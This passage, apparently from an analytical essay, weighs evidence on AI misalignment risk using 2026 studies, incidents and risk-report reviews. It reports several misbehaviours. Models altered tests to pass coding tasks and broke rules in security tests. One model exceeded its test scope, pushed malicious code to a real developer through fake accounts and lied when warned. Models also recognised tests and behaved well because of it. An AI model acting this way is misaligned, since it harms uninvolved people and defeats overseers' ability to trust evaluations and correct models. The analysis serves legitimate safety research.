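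Højmark and colleagues also tested two models whose training by the safety organisation Redwood Research had led them to cheat on coding tasks by altering the tests. They measured how far beliefs about the grader shifted the models' coding style. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating one. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating one. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats, so the models had probably learned something broader than one way of cheating. This is some evidence against the view that bad habits stay confined to the tasks on which models learn them.

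### Cheating in security tests

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers models that companies had finished training. AISI tests hacking ability by hiding a string of characters in a simulated network and asking a model to find it within set rules. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model broke those rules or went outside the task, for example by searching the internet for the solution. AISI did not prompt the models to cheat, but every model tried to in some runs.

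The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs, 11.4% of GPT-5.5's, 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 9.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's, with 475 runs per model. The differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The true rates may all be higher, because AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and it may have missed some.

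Some of the cheating fits both views. The tasks require hacking, and a model could misunderstand which hacking is allowed. When AISI asked models about what they had done, the models often described it as allowed, and called it wrong less than half the time. Critics would expect this sort of confusion. But in some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A misunderstanding can't explain those runs, which are much more likely if the model prioritizes finding the answer over following the rules.

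AISI also found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. This doesn't fit the view that greater capability by itself makes models less obedient, or the expectation of some critics that failures would become rarer as models improved. AISI concludes that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models. If so, knowing only that a new model is more capable isn't enough to predict whether it will cheat more or less often. Each attempt could still do more damage, since a more capable model may find shortcuts that are more harmful and harder to detect.

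### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, a similar test affected real people. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

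XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 concluded that its target used software from a public code-sharing site. It picked a project on the site without properly checking the connection, proposed a change containing malicious code to the project's real developer, who was not part of the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called it an honest mistake, appeared to fix the change, and then tried to add the malicious code again. Nobody approved the change, and AISI found no actual harm.

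Some of the tasks had faulty instructions that put the network needed for the solution off limits, but this doesn't explain why the model deceived a person who had just objected. The model was pursuing the objective it had received, and there is no evidence in the record that it had ambitions of its own. Still, an incident like this seems perhaps three times as likely if training teaches models to value success over people's intentions than if it doesn't. The incident doesn't support the further claim that such models will seek power for its own sake or keep it after the task is over. That claim matters more for Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises.

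Multiplying the likelihood ratios for reward-seeking, cheating and this incident would overstate the evidence, because all three could result from rewarding models for completing tasks that a computer can score. Together they are not much stronger evidence than the strongest one alone.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The list shows that this behaviour isn't limited to one test, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the times agents behaved well.

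Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a better idea of how rare serious cases are. In four earlier incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe.

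Four incidents in 481 million transcripts understates the danger, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. The first search, which found three of the incidents, covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Serious incidents were rare even in those tests, as critics would expect. This is also consistent with the safety arguments, because a model that seeks reward has no reason to attack anyone unless doing so raises its score.

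### Improvement, and models that suspect a test

Anthropic and AISI both later compared Mythos 5 with other models. XenoSpectrum reports that both found it the most aggressive, and that newer models did the same things far less. Critics had predicted this kind of improvement. People who make safety arguments should not be very surprised either, because most of them expect training to remove much of the misbehaviour that developers can see. If critics gave the improvement an 85% chance and the other side 65%, the improvement favours the critics by about 1.3 to 1.

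Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have helped the newer models behave better, but AISI can't rule out that those models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested.

Suppose a company thinks a new model is equally likely to be trustworthy or reward-seeking. In each test, a trustworthy model behaves well 98% of the time and a reward-seeking one 70% of the time. If the model behaves well in ten independent tests, the likelihood ratio is (0.98/0.70)<sup>10</sup>, or about 29, and the company's confidence that the model is trustworthy rises from 50% to 97%.

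Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a reward-seeking model would recognise every test and behave as well as a trustworthy model. The ratio falls to about 8 and the credence to 88%. However many tests of the same kind the company adds, the ratio will stay below 10 and the credence below 91%. If a reward-seeking model were certain to recognise the tests, the company's credence would stay at 50% after the model passed them.

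Bad behaviour is still informative, because a model has the most incentive to behave well when it detects a likely test. But people worried about AI can't dismiss every good result by saying that the model recognised the test. If they believe dangerous models recognise tests, they should expect those models to pass. If they predicted failure and mention test recognition only after the model passes, they are reasoning like the court in Yudkowsky's witch trial example, which treated both a good life and a bad one as evidence of guilt.

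Direct evidence shows that some models recognise tests. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the task, some models treated it as a trap and sided with the user, reasoning that the grader would really reward this. The researchers therefore trained beliefs about the grader's preference into the model instead. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. They doubt that their method will keep working if future models notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

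*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) extends the problem to the alignment test scores that companies publish. Cotra writes that outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model better behaved or taught it to do well on those tests. To decide how much to trust a good score, they would need to know how the company trained the model.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

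If models mostly behave well in tests but might recognise that they are being tested, a company needs other grounds for thinking them safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that severe, hidden misalignment is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, the training methods and the results of alignment tests. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. As ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

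Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that case for METR. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

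A low risk today is consistent with both the safety arguments and the criticism of them. Critics expect it because they think models mostly do what people intend, while people who make the safety arguments think models are still too weak to do much worse. Jurkovic and colleagues give a reason closer to the second. If they are right, the main reason for reassurance will gradually disappear as models become more capable, and evidence about alignment or control will have to replace it.

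That may already be happening in AI research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic had become less sure of its "low" rating for this risk because its best tests could no longer measure further improvement.

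A lack of known incidents is not firm evidence that a model is safe. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into a real organisation's systems in January. The break-in happened during a test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's reasoning, but it went unnoticed for about seven months.
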